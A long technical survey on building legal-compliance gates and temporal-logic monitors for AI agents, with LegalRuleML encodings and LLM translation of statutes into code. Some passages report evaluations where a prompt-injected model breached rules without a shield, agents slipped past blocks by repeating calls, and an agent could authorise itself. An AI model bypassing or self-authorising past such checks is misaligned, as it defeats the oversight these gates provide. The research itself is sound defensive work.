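Suppose a British software company sues an Italian customer in Bologna over an unpaid bill. Their contract sets compensation of €20,000 for non-payment but does not say which law governs it. The Italian courts have jurisdiction because the defendant is based in Italy, and the court in Bologna is competent because it covers the defendant's address. Under the Rome Convention, which an EU regulation has since replaced, the contract falls under the law of the country most closely connected with it. This is presumably the country of the party providing the characteristic service, here the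 software, so the court applies English law. In the example, English law requires payment in full, whereas Italian law would have let the judge reduce an excessive sum.

In this case, the program never queries the Italian rule on excessive sums, so it has no conflict to resolve and does not rank English law above Italian law. If a programmer put both countries' contract rules into one defeasible theory, the two rules would conflict. No general ranking would fix this, because one that put English law first would give the wrong answer in the next case, where Italian law applies.

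Modules can also contain competing interpretations of the same law. When one system queries another about such a law, a sceptical answer misleads, because "no proof of liability" sounds like "no liability". A credulous answer reports each outcome with the interpretation behind it. In the Telekom dispute, the appeal court in Cologne held in February 2020 that Article 5 applied only if a US authority had ordered the company to comply. The appeal court in Hamburg thought that the sanctions alone were enough, and the CJEU agreed in December 2021. Before that ruling, a sceptical checker would have found no proof that ending the contract was a breach, while a credulous one would have reported that it was a breach on Hamburg's interpretation.

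*Arg-tuProlog* (Calegari, Contissa and colleagues) presents a working tool for reasoning in this modular way with the rules and interpretations of several legal systems. LegalRuleML can record each rule's jurisdiction as a label, which a program can use to sort the rules into modules.

A gate has a harder task than a court, because it has to decide before there is a dispute, when it is still uncertain which court will hear the case. In 2000, a French court applied French law to Yahoo's US auction site. The site offered Nazi memorabilia, which was legal in the US but not in France, and the court ordered Yahoo to block access. An agent that lists goods on a website may face the same problem in every country where people can see the listing. The gate therefore has to start from the main module of each country whose courts might take the case, and compare the results.

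The modular model leaves out rules so important to a country that its courts apply them even to contracts governed by foreign law. The Blocking Regulation behaves like such a rule. Article 5 binds companies because they are incorporated in the EU, whichever law governs their contracts, so Telekom could not have avoided it by choosing New York law.

A court can treat a foreign rule as a norm or as a fact. For the court in Bologna, the English rule on compensation is a norm, because Italian law requires the court to apply it. For a German court in the Telekom case, the US sanctions are facts rather than norms. Article 4 of the Regulation bars EU courts from recognising or enforcing any foreign judgment or official decision that gives effect to the listed laws. As facts, the sanctions may be the company's reason for ending the contract, and they determine how much the company might lose by continuing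 it.

A German court therefore faces no conflict of duties, but the company does, because both systems can punish it. A gate checks calls for the company, so it should evaluate each system separately and not combine the verdicts. For a US law in the annex, it should report the US verdict to the company's lawyers as a risk, but never refuse a call because of it.

### Recent proposals for agents

Heydari and Leowald apply λ_law, their proposed extension of Catala, to a company that faces both EU and US sanctions connected with Russia. The company's lawyers want to argue that a measure against it is disproportionate. A language model finds the closest European precedent and maps it onto the company's facts. A separate program checks that the precedent exists, that the comparison is well formed and that the argument covers every stage of the proportionality test. It also checks that the argument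 does not contradict the US sanctions rules.

That last check treats US law as a norm the argument must satisfy. If the US law is listed in the annex to the Blocking Regulation, the same check would steer an EU company towards complying with it. The proposed types O(τ), P(τ) and F(τ) do not identify the legal system a duty comes from, so the program could not distinguish the two situations unless someone added a label for the legal system. The output is also a memorandum for lawyers, so λ_law is more useful for preparing a decision than for judging an agent's next call.

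Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) address the agent's actions directly in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, registers each agent under a legal person who is accountable for it. A component called the legal interlock checks the agent's actions against contracts and other legal documents that contain machine-readable clauses.

A "legal context clause" in these documents deals with the choice of law by naming the jurisdictions and kinds of activity in which the agent operates and referring to the relevant statutes and court decisions. For each act, the system selects provisions by the other party's jurisdiction, the type of data and the type of activity. If someone has turned a provision into code, the system runs the code. Otherwise, a semantic evaluator assesses the provision's text or a responsible person decides. The verdict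 is "allow", "deny", "escalate" or "forward", where "forward" passes the decision to another system the parties have designated. The record lists every provision applied and its version, which would help a company show whether the freeze on Bank Melli was already in force when its agent acted.

The legal context clause selects provisions, but Blycha and colleagues do not describe it as ranking them. If it selected both the Blocking Regulation and the US sanctions, the clauses could not determine which one prevails, and the appropriate verdict would be "escalate". That verdict is sensible, provided someone has noticed that the two provisions conflict.

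Another safeguard in AULA lets a machine learning component change an "allow" to a "deny" or an escalation, but never a "deny" to an "allow". This prevents a mistaken or manipulated model from authorising a forbidden payment. But if the component denies a service to a sanctioned customer because of US sanctions, an EU company may have complied with a law it is forbidden to follow. For customers under sanctions listed in the annex, the component should only be able to escalate.

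AULA also has clauses that allow an act only if every named party's software allows it. If a US bank's software blocks a payment because of sanctions while the EU company's software allows it, the records can show which party's software stopped the payment, which would help the EU company if the customer sued. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so nobody yet knows how often agents would run into such conflicts or how quickly people would resolve them.

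## Deadlines, duration and temporal logic

A company that must delete a customer's record usually has until a certain date to do so, whereas a ban on opening the record applies at every moment. The rules in the earlier sections treat both simply as obligations. A checker that ignores the difference could report a breach on the first day of a thirty-day period, or never report one even if the record is not deleted.

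### How duties differ in time

When Amantea and colleagues encoded parts of the GDPR for the hospital in Turin, they sorted duties by when they apply. A punctual duty applies at a single moment, such as a duty to open sealed bids at noon. Other duties stay in force for a period. A maintenance duty requires something at every moment of the period, and an achievement duty requires it only once. The hospital's duty to be able to prove a patient's consent is a maintenance duty, because an auditor can ask for the proof at any time. Prohibitions are usually maintenance duties too. The duty to report a leak of personal data is an achievement duty. Article 33 of the GDPR gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to report the leak after learning of it.

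Some achievement duties accept early performance (Amantea and colleagues call them preemptive), and some outlive a missed deadline (perdurant). All four combinations occur:

| | Lapses at the deadline | Outlives the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early performance counts | supply an insurance certificate for a tender by Friday | pay the rent by the first of the month |
| Early performance does not count | warn customers in the hour before a planned outage | report a data leak within 72 hours |

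Regorous, the compliance checker that Amantea and colleagues use, has a separate operator for each cell of this table and another for maintenance duties. Choosing the wrong one can do harm. Article 33 requires a late report to explain the delay, so the duty to report continues after the 72 hours. If a programmer picks an operator for duties that lapse, the report disappears from the agent's task list at hour 72, although the company still has to send it.

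### Verdicts in the middle of a run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what happens along a single sequence of states, called a run. Its operators are often written G and F, but F already stands for prohibition here, so the formulas below use the alternative symbols:

- □p: p holds now and at every later state ("always").
- ◇p: p holds now or at some later state ("eventually").
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds until then.
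- p W q: the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p holds throughout.

Plain LTL counts states, not hours. Metric versions add time limits, as in ◇≤72h p.

A monitor can observe only what has happened so far in a run, so *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses three verdicts. A formula is satisfied if every possible continuation of the run makes it true, violated if every continuation makes it false, and open otherwise.

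| Norm | Formula | What satisfies it during the run | What violates it during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| never export the database | □¬export | nothing | an export |
| report the leak at some point | ◇report | a report | nothing |
| report the leak within 72 hours | ◇≤72h report | a report in time | 72 hours without a report |
| do not open the file before destroying it | ¬open U destroyed | the destruction | opening the file first |

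Suppose an agent discovers a leak at nine on Monday morning and must report it by nine on Thursday. If the agent then proposes to send a newsletter, there is no reason to block the call, because the duty to report is open both before and after it. The same is true of nearly every other call before the deadline. If the agent is idle when the deadline passes, a gate that runs only when the agent acts will not detect the missed deadline. Deadlines therefore need a timer that starts a check without a call, and ideally a reminder well in advance.

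Alamdari and colleagues compute the verdicts by progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For example, the rule □(leak → ◇≤72h report) requires a report within 72 hours of every leak.

1. Before any leak, the formula stays as it is.
2. When the agent discovers a leak, it becomes ◇≤72h report ∧ □(leak → ◇≤72h report).
3. Ten hours later, the first part has shrunk to ◇≤62h report.
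4. When the agent files the report, the first part disappears and the general rule remains.

Their own system handles plain LTL, without the countdown. They prove that its "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are correct if the labels for the individual events are correct. The remaining formula lists the obligations the agent still has to meet, and software can put it into plain words for the agent.

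The verdict "open" applies both to an agent that has not yet exported anything, which could stop now without a breach, and to an agent with an unreported leak, which could not. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a finer scale, on which the unreported leak counts as "currently violated" for as long as later actions could still correct it. A gate needs this distinction to decide whether an agent may end its session.

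### The dispute over LTL

Writing the law directly in LTL can misstate it, and Governatori devised the fictional Privacy Act to show how. LTL is attractive because it has good tools and a long record in checking hardware and software. If a prohibition is treated as a maintenance duty, "A is forbidden" becomes □¬A. If a permission is the absence of that prohibition, as in standard deontic logic, "A is permitted" becomes ¬□¬A, which is equivalent to ◇A, or "A eventually happens".

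As before, A stands for collecting personal data, B for destroying it unread, C for the court order and D for collecting medical data. The Act's duty to destroy the data depends on a breach, which would be □¬A ∧ A. This can never be true, because "always" includes the present. Governatori therefore gives the operator ⊗ a temporal meaning. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some point and q holds then or later. He also writes the exception for court orders into the condition of the ban, which gives four formulas:

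- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → ◇A
- N3: □¬A → □¬D
- N4: ◇A → ◇D

In the test case, an entity without a court order collects personal and medical data at time 1 and destroys the personal data at time 2. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. At time 1, N3 is true because the entity did collect personal data, which makes the formula's "if" part false. N4 is true because both collections happen. The entity therefore satisfies all four formulas and counts as compliant, although collecting the medical data was illegal.

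Alechina and colleagues reply that "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". Under N2, an investigator who obtains a court order and then decides not to use it has broken the Act. N3 has the opposite fault, since an illegal collection of personal data switches off the ban on medical data. They sort runs with three formulas of their own:

- Fully compliant: □(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □(¬C ∧ A → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D)
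- Violating: ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of these. The test case is violating because at time 1 the entity collects medical data without a court order.

Governatori had anticipated this reply, conceding that the paper's translation is naive and that LTL can describe the compliant runs. Governatori objects that people must first work out which norms hold when, and which runs violate them, so the formulas only repeat an analysis they have already done. Amantea and colleagues later described this as a need for an "external oracle".

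Alechina and colleagues are right about what LTL can express, and Governatori's example refutes only one way of translating norms. He also goes too far in calling the correct formulas useless for a runtime check, because someone has to analyse the Act only once, and the formulas can then classify any number of runs that nobody anticipated.

His objection is stronger when the law changes. Section 3 depends on whether collecting personal data is permitted, but the LTL formulas don't represent that permission. They use C, a court order, in its place, because a person worked out that only a court order gives that permission. Suppose an amendment also permits collection with the customer's consent. In defeasible deontic logic, the programmer adds one rule, consent ⇒P A, and ranks it above the ban. The existing rule P A ⇒P D then extends the permission to medical data. In LTL, the programmer has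 to find every place where C stood for "permitted" and change all three formulas.

The formulas also need a deadline before a monitor can use them, since it cannot establish ¬◇B while a run continues. Alechina and colleagues add that "not read until destroyed" would describe the defence better than B does. Under that version, the formula is violated as soon as the agent opens the file. A gate that blocks calls leading to a violation would therefore stop the agent from forfeiting the defence, without the in-house rule that the defeasible deontic logic encoding needed.

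Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, had already found a middle way while formalising US rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as specified in a second rule, which says that donations of source plasma need no test. They extend LTL with labels for obligations (o) and permissions (p), and let one rule refer to another:

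- 1.o: donation(x) ∧ ¬by{2}(¬◇test(x)) ↝ ◇test(x)
- 2.p: donation(x) ∧ sourcePlasma(x) ↝ ¬◇test(x)

The expression by{2}(…) is true if rule 2 yields the statement in brackets. For a plasma donation, rule 2 yields "no test needed", so rule 1 does not apply. The program computes which duties hold, which answers much of Governatori's objection. Section 3 of the Privacy Act fits the same pattern. Its ban on medical data would apply unless the listed permissions yield A, and a new permission would only need to be added to the list.

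Dinesh and colleagues advise against merging a rule and its exceptions into one formula, because the merged formula can be exponentially larger than the original rules. The full testing rule, for example, has six exceptions, which other rules qualify further. However, their system has no operator for repair, and a permission matters only when another rule refers to it.

### Agents under temporal rules

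A company could avoid formulas by asking a language model to look for breaches in an agent's log. Alamdari and colleagues tested this on artificial logs with a simple pattern, where one event must follow another. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the events, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this pattern but declined in the same way on a more complex one. In another experiment, on agents' logs from three simulated environments, a temporal monitor using event labels from a small model found violations more reliably than the largest models did alone. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model trained to answer many yes-or-no questions about a step at once, which could supply such labels.

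Most temporal rules in tests with agents concern the sequence of actions. A gate can decide immediately whether an action breaks such a rule, because the rule depends only on what has already happened. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. One rule lets the agent read an order only after it has identified the customer and confirmed that the order is theirs. The software checks each tool call before it runs and makes the model generate another if the call breaks a rule. Conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks.

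Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, applied the approach to the GDPR. Their rules require consent before processing and forbid any mention of a person after that person has asked for erasure:

□(erasure(s) → □¬mentions(s))

With perfect labels, no attempt to provoke a violation succeeded. Deliberately corrupting 10% of the labels let up to 12% of the attacks succeed and produced a false-positive rate of up to 16%. The consent rule, as stated, requires only that the customer consented at some earlier point, so it would still be true after she withdrew her consent. A safer rule would require that she has consented and not withdrawn since.

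In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated a planner that arranges medical evacuations and sends casualty records to hospitals. Across 400 episodes, the planner reached a forbidden state in 77.0% without a shield (their term for the gate) and in none with it. With the shield, deliveries of the record fell from 100% to 85%, and every failure occurred in an episode where the planner could not reach any compliant hospital. In about four fifths of the episodes where the shield refused an action, the planner still found a lawful solution.

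The planner in these episodes was a fixed script that knew the travel times but not the rules, so the 77% does not measure how often a language model would break them. Kekatos and colleagues also ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a malicious instruction planted in its input. It reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield and in none of 12 with it. The shield also checks locations and the content of texts, so the temporal rules do not account for all of its effect. Seven of nine attacks designed for the study succeeded against the temporal rules alone.

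At first, the shield also let the agent call the tool that issues release authorisations, so it could authorise itself and then release the record. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation. Any rule that requires an earlier approval needs the same protection.

One of the norms that Kekatos and colleagues encode requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within the hour. They express it as a condition that the aircraft may launch only if there is a casualty report from the past hour. This gives the gate a definite verdict on every launch, but an aircraft that never takes off violates nothing. A launch 61 minutes after the report does violate the rule, so a strict gate would refuse it, although a late evacuation is better than none. The encoding therefore prohibits late performance of a duty that continues after its deadline. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge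 that their framework has no duties about the future, which is why its verdicts are never left pending.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, do include such duties. In their example, a travel agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and must eventually book the trip:

- ¬book W distanceChecked
- □(under500km → □¬flight)
- ◇booked

An agent that checks the distance and then stops has broken only the last rule. The shield reminds the agent of its open duties and suggests a useful next call. While a duty is open, it also blocks the call that would end the session, until the number of calls reaches a limit.

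Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55% to 64%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 23% to 26%. Guards that only blocked calls helped less, often because the agents kept repeating the blocked call. A language model translated the manuals into formulas, and Anand and colleagues say these translations are not guaranteed to be correct.

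Keeping the session open works for a booking but not for a report due in three days. If a duty is still pending when the session ends, the software has to hand it to a scheduler or a person.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) enforces only rules that a monitor can decide before the run ends, and leaves "eventually" rules to an audit afterwards. It tested seven models on artificial workflows, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Blocking a wrong call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models, although the block was closer to a reminder than to a gate, because a model could get the call through by repeating it. A stricter version stopped the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four models because they had no chance to recover. Stopping a run is also legally risky if the agent is still obliged to report or delete something.

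Nobody has tested long deadlines properly, partly because the usual benchmarks lack the data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, against metric temporal rules. A typical rule requires approval before an irreversible action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky kind, and a keyword filter would have done as well. The recordings also lack timestamps, so they cannot show whether an agent met a deadline.

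### What temporal rules leave out

These systems check compliance with company manuals or selected legal duties, where someone has already settled which rule applies. None of them uses a superiority relation. Kahani and colleagues would add the GDPR's exceptions to the right to erasure by hand. If two temporal rules require opposite acts, no run can satisfy both, and the formulas don't show which rule takes priority.

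Most of the systems also have only weak permission, so they cannot make a norm like section 3 of the Privacy Act depend on whether someone granted a permission.

In the system of Kahani and colleagues, later events cannot make an earlier violation compliant. This is correct for an unlawful disclosure but not for a late payment made with the agreed interest. Repair is possible only if the programmer writes it as a separate duty.

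A company can divide the work between two programs. A defeasible deontic engine derives which duties are in force, and a temporal monitor tracks each duty until the agent fulfils or breaks it. After an illegal collection of personal data, the engine would derive the duty to destroy it. If the statute set a limit of one day, the engine would pass the monitor the formula ¬open U≤24h destroyed, which means that the file must be destroyed within 24 hours and not opened before then. The monitor would check whether the agent complied and report the result to the engine, which determines whether the original breach counts as repaired.

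### When the law changes before the deadline

A duty can also outlast the norm that created it. If a company discovers a leak and an amendment 30 hours later shortens the reporting period from 72 hours to 24, the report's deadline depends on more than the new period.

| Treatment of leaks already discovered | Report due | Verdict at hour 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the old period continues to apply | hour 72 | open |
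| the new period applies, counted from discovery | hour 24 | violated |
| the new period applies, counted from the amendment | hour 54 | open |

In the middle row, the company is in breach of a deadline that had already passed when the new period was introduced. Legislators often avoid this with transitional provisions, which the programmer has to encode along with the new period.

Progression makes it fairly easy to represent the options, because it separates pending duties from the general rule. At hour 30, before the amendment, the monitor holds

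◇≤42h report ∧ □(leak → ◇≤72h report)

If parliament repeals the rule for the future only, the operator deletes the second part and keeps the first. If a court declares the rule void from the start, the operator deletes both. Alamdari and colleagues see an advantage in progression because operators can add or remove formulas without rebuilding the monitor. But an operator who removes the whole formula after a repeal for the future only also deletes the duty to file a report that the company may still owe.

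A newly added formula has the opposite problem, since it starts with no record of earlier events. If a new law requires an approval before each export, the monitor won't count an approval given the day before the formula was added unless the operator replays the log. Whether that approval should count is the same legal question as whether a duty can be performed early.

An engine has to judge each act by the rules in force when it happened. Suppose parliament repeals the Privacy Act's ban, for the future only, after an entity has illegally collected personal data but before it has destroyed the data. An engine that applies today's rules to the whole log will wrongly find no breach and no duty to destroy the data. The log must therefore record which version of the rules was used for each verdict. Criminal law can require an exception, because many legal systems apply a later, milder law to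 earlier offences.

An amendment can also affect work that has not started. Amantea and colleagues keep the legal rules separate from the hospital's processes, so after an amendment someone changes the rules and Regorous identifies the processes that no longer comply. An operator of agents should recheck stored plans and scheduled calls in the same way, because a deletion that the gate approved on Friday for the following week may have become illegal by Monday.

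## Writing norms down in LegalRuleML and turning them into executable rules

LegalRuleML is an XML format for storing rules together with details of the laws they come from. OASIS, a body that publishes open technical standards, approved it in 2021. The rule C ⇒P A means that a court order permits the collection of personal data, but it doesn't show which section of the Privacy Act it comes from, when that section took effect or which country's parliament passed it. A gate needs these details to select the norms in force for a call, and its operator needs them to find the rules that an amendment affects.

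### What the format can record

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) provides these main elements:

| What to record | Element | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| definitions and rules of conduct | `ConstitutiveStatement`, `PrescriptiveStatement` | each holds an if-then rule; only a prescriptive one can conclude a duty or permission |
| deontic operators | `Obligation`, `Prohibition`, `Permission`, `Right` | each can name who bears the duty or benefits from the permission |
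| strength of a rule | `StrictStrength`, `DefeasibleStrength`, `Defeater` | the three kinds of rule in defeasible logic |
| priorities | `OverrideStatement` | names the rule that wins and the rule that loses |
| duties and their repairs | `SuborderList` | each entry takes effect once someone has violated all the entries before it |
| sanctions | `PenaltyStatement`, `ReparationStatement` | the first holds the sanction, the second ties it to a norm |
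| periods of validity | `TemporalCharacteristic` | gives the date on which a norm starts or stops being in force, effective or applicable |
| territory or subject matter | `Jurisdiction` | for example, Scotland only |
| source text | `LegalSource` | points to a provision, which an `Association` links to rules |
| rival interpretations | `Alternatives` | lists mutually exclusive versions of a rule |

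The dates in LegalRuleML apply to the norm itself, so a deadline within a duty, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data leak, has to go into the wording of the predicate. An obligation can also link to an outside definition of a term such as "achievement obligation", but the link has an effect only if the engine can interpret it.

Because sanctions are separate elements, one ban can have several, each with its own dates. OASIS gives the example of statutory damages that rise from $500 in 2000 to $750 in 2006 and $1,000 in 2010. An engine can select the amount that applied when the offence took place.

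`Alternatives` would have suited the dispute between the Cologne and Hamburg courts over Article 5 of the Blocking Regulation. A company could have stored both readings, linked them to Article 5 and used another element, `Context`, to specify which reading applies in each jurisdiction.

### Two sections of the Privacy Act in markup

The following listing encodes sections 1 and 2 of the fictional Privacy Act. It uses plain words in place of the XML for predicates and omits prefixes and the definitions of the two sources.

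```xml
<PrescriptiveStatement key="ban">
  <Rule>
    <hasStrength><DefeasibleStrength/></hasStrength>
    <then><Prohibition> collect personal data </Prohibition></then>
  </Rule>
</PrescriptiveStatement>

<PrescriptiveStatement key="order">
  <Rule>
    <hasStrength><DefeasibleStrength/></hasStrength>
    <if> court order </if>
    <then><Permission> collect personal data </Permission></then>
  </Rule>
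</PrescriptiveStatement>

<OverrideStatement>
  <Override over="#order" under="#ban"/>
</OverrideStatement>

<PenaltyStatement key="destroy">
  <Obligation> destroy the data unread </Obligation>
</PenaltyStatement>

<ReparationStatement>
  <Reparation key="repair">
    <appliesPenalty keyref="#destroy"/>
    <toPrescriptiveStatement keyref="#ban"/>
  </Reparation>
</ReparationStatement>

<Association>
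  <appliesSource keyref="#section1"/>
  <toTarget keyref="#ban"/>
  <toTarget keyref="#order"/>
</Association>

<Association>
  <appliesSource keyref="#section2"/>
  <toTarget keyref="#destroy"/>
  <toTarget keyref="#repair"/>
</Association>
```

"Penalty" is an odd name for destroying the data, since the Act treats destruction as a defence. But OASIS defines the element broadly as a sanction, which can be a punishment or a correction. The same markup therefore covers both an act that remedies a breach and a fine that doesn't.

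### From markup to defeasible logic

A separate engine has to compute verdicts from a LegalRuleML file, after someone translates the file into that engine's rules. OASIS designed the format to be independent of any particular logic, and labels the chapter on how exceptions, conflicts and repairs work "non-normative", meaning that it explains the standard but isn't binding.

Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, built such a translation from a draft of the standard. Their target was modal defeasible logic, a close relative of DDL, and they added the translator to SPINdle, an open-source reasoner written in Java. The main correspondences are:

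| LegalRuleML | Modal defeasible logic |
|---|---|
| factual statement | fact |
| constitutive statement | strict rule, unless the file gives another strength |
| prescriptive statement | defeasible rule, unless the file gives another strength |
| override of r₁ by r₂ | r₂ > r₁ |
| penalty tied to a norm | the penalty's duties, added to the end of the norm with ⊗ |
| violation of the duty O q, as a premise | the two premises O q and ¬q |

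They tested it on the Australian telecommunications code, where 84 statements became 84 rules and 10 overrides became 10 priorities.

Some of these choices can change a verdict. Suppose a definition classifies all health records as personal data, with an exception for anonymised records. If the author forgets to state the definition's strength, it becomes a strict rule, which the exception can never defeat.

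The treatment of penalties is riskier because it turns every fine marked up as a penalty into a repair. The unlicensed lender from the earlier example would again count as compliant after paying the fine. To avoid this, whoever encodes the law has to write such a fine as a separate rule that applies after a violation.

That rule also needs care, because the format allows a premise to refer either to a duty or to a whole rule. If it refers to a whole rule, Lam and Hashmi's definition also counts the rule as violated when its conditions aren't met. Suppose a supplier may suspend a customer's account if the customer violates the rule on paying invoices. A customer who never received an invoice would then count as a violator, and the supplier could suspend the account. Referring to the duty itself avoids this error, because the translation then requires that the customer had a duty to pay and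 breached it.

The translation also drops the metadata and the markup for violations and compliance, so they are missing when the program converts the rules back into LegalRuleML. The operator should therefore keep the LegalRuleML file as the master copy and make all changes there. The gate also has to select rules by date and jurisdiction before translating them, or the executable rules may include both a repealed rule and its replacement. Lam and Hashmi describe no translation for rival interpretations, so someone has to choose an interpretation before the rules are translated.

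### Why two engines can disagree

Two engines can read every rule and priority in a file the same way and still return different verdicts, because the basic markup does not specify whether ambiguity is blocked or propagated. In the earlier example of a supplier that one database lists as sanctioned and another as cleared, an ambiguity-blocking engine permits the payment and an ambiguity-propagating engine does not. Lam and Hashmi note that blocking is normal for definitions, while some legal settings call for propagation, and they leave the choice open.

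Engines can also differ on whether a breach of duty has been repaired. OASIS describes Governatori and Rotolo's rule for merging a duty with the duty that applies when the first is breached. An engine that applies this rule treats a data leak as repaired if it was reported, while one that doesn't will flag an unrepaired breach of duty.

A company that receives a rule file from a regulator should therefore ask which logic the rules were written for. The file can identify this logic through a link, but the company also needs test cases with expected verdicts and should run them on its own engine.

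### Who writes the rules

Experts have written most formal rules by hand, and the work is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence from large projects suggesting that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day.

Experts also encode the same law differently. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into DDL. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

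Small mistakes are also easy to make. In Lam and Hashmi's sample contract, special orders carry a surcharge, but premium customers are exempt. Their rule for the exemption has the premises specialOrder(X) and premiumCustomer(Y), but no premise that customer Y placed order X. Once the records contain one premium customer, the rule exempts every special order.

Language models could do much of this work. Horner and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 short passages from the telecommunications code that deal with complaints. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. The researchers compared the output with 52 expert-written rules and counted a match if both the premises and the conclusion had the same meaning.

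| Method | Rules produced | Matches | Share of the experts' rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, prompt only | 57 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 47 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, trained further on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 picks the predicates, GPT-4o writes the rules | 44 | 29 | 56% |

The models labelled every predicate in this comparison correctly as an obligation, prohibition or permission. The scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy because each expert rule could match only one generated rule, so if a model correctly split one rule into two, the second counted as an error.

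The rules would still have failed in a gate. The permission to close a complaint requires compliance with certain other clauses. The models wrote this requirement as a premise such as "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but no rule for that clause produced this conclusion, so the permission could never apply. They also used several names for the same condition, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which an engine treats as unrelated.

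The researchers left out priorities because the passages contained few of them. Without priorities, the customer's consent cannot defeat the ban on closing a complaint, so a gate that requires a permission blocks a lawful call.

One of the worked examples in the prompt was doubtful. The code forbids some providers from disclosing personal information except as required to manage a complaint with the ombudsman, but the example turns this exception into a duty to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks. The traffic sign example had a similar problem, since it required every driver to make a U-turn.

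### Valid syntax and correct law

Translating law into Catala is harder for a language model because there is little Catala code to learn from. For *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) collected 591 French provisions on taxes, inheritance and benefits, along with their published Catala translations, and set aside 89 for testing. They gave the models the text of each provision and existing code that defined the relevant data types.

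Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid code for 2.2% of the test provisions. One similar example raised the share to 46.1%, and sixteen raised it to 88.8%. Two smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on the collection reached 93.3%.

The 88.8% figure measures valid syntax, but Heydari and Leowald cite it as evidence for the much stronger claim that a language model can translate statutes into λ_law. A program has valid syntax if a parser can read it, but it can still contain the wrong amount, miss an exception or apply to the wrong people. Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the programs on test cases, and they do not claim that the code is usable without edits.

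In one of their examples, about a housing benefit, the published translation applies an amount of €8,181 from January 2023 until the end of September. A trained model produced nearly identical code but applied the amount until the end of December. If the program also contains the amount for October onwards, Catala may report a conflict for those three months. If it doesn't, the program pays out the old amount without an error. In another case, a model wrote "up to 30 April" where the published code has "before 1 May". The two mean the same, but the different wording lowered the model's similarity score.

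Compiling and running the code is a stronger test. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a language model extracted rules about dates from legal documents and translated them into Catala, so that the compiler could recompute the dates. Of 45 programs, 40 compiled and ran. The main problem remains, because if the model misreads a date in the document, the extracted rules and the Catala program contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

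Tests with known answers catch more errors. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used tax returns prepared by accountants to test programs that recent models had written from US tax forms and their instructions. On the first attempt, GPT-6's program got 95% of the returns completely right and Claude Opus 5.5's got 52.5%. When the models could first run their programs on a separate set of solved returns and correct the errors, the scores rose to 100% and 95%.

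These results show that current models can write large legal programs correctly when they have enough solved cases to learn from. Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because their instructions need far less interpretation than a statute. Most norms that a gate would apply have no comparable collection of solved cases, so the operator has to commission one from lawyers.

The lawyers' answers may also reflect a mistaken reading of the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) therefore tested rules for deciding which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized against the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports. Four models wrote the rules from different selections of the legal texts. For three of the models, Bae's method of selecting provisions appeared to help more when the rules were graded against Bae's own reading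 of the law than against the companies' disclosures. Bae treats this result as exploratory, but it is a reason not to let the person who wrote the rules also write all the tests.

A more cautious approach is to have people write the rules and use the language model only to supply inputs. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a system for Dutch insolvency law, does this with a Catala program written by hand.

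### Matching each rule to its provision

OASIS asks for a one-to-one correspondence between groups of rules and units of the legal text, such as sections. Researchers in AI and law call this isomorphism. It lets a lawyer check the rules for one section against that section alone, and it shows which text gives a rule its authority, since only the text is legally binding.

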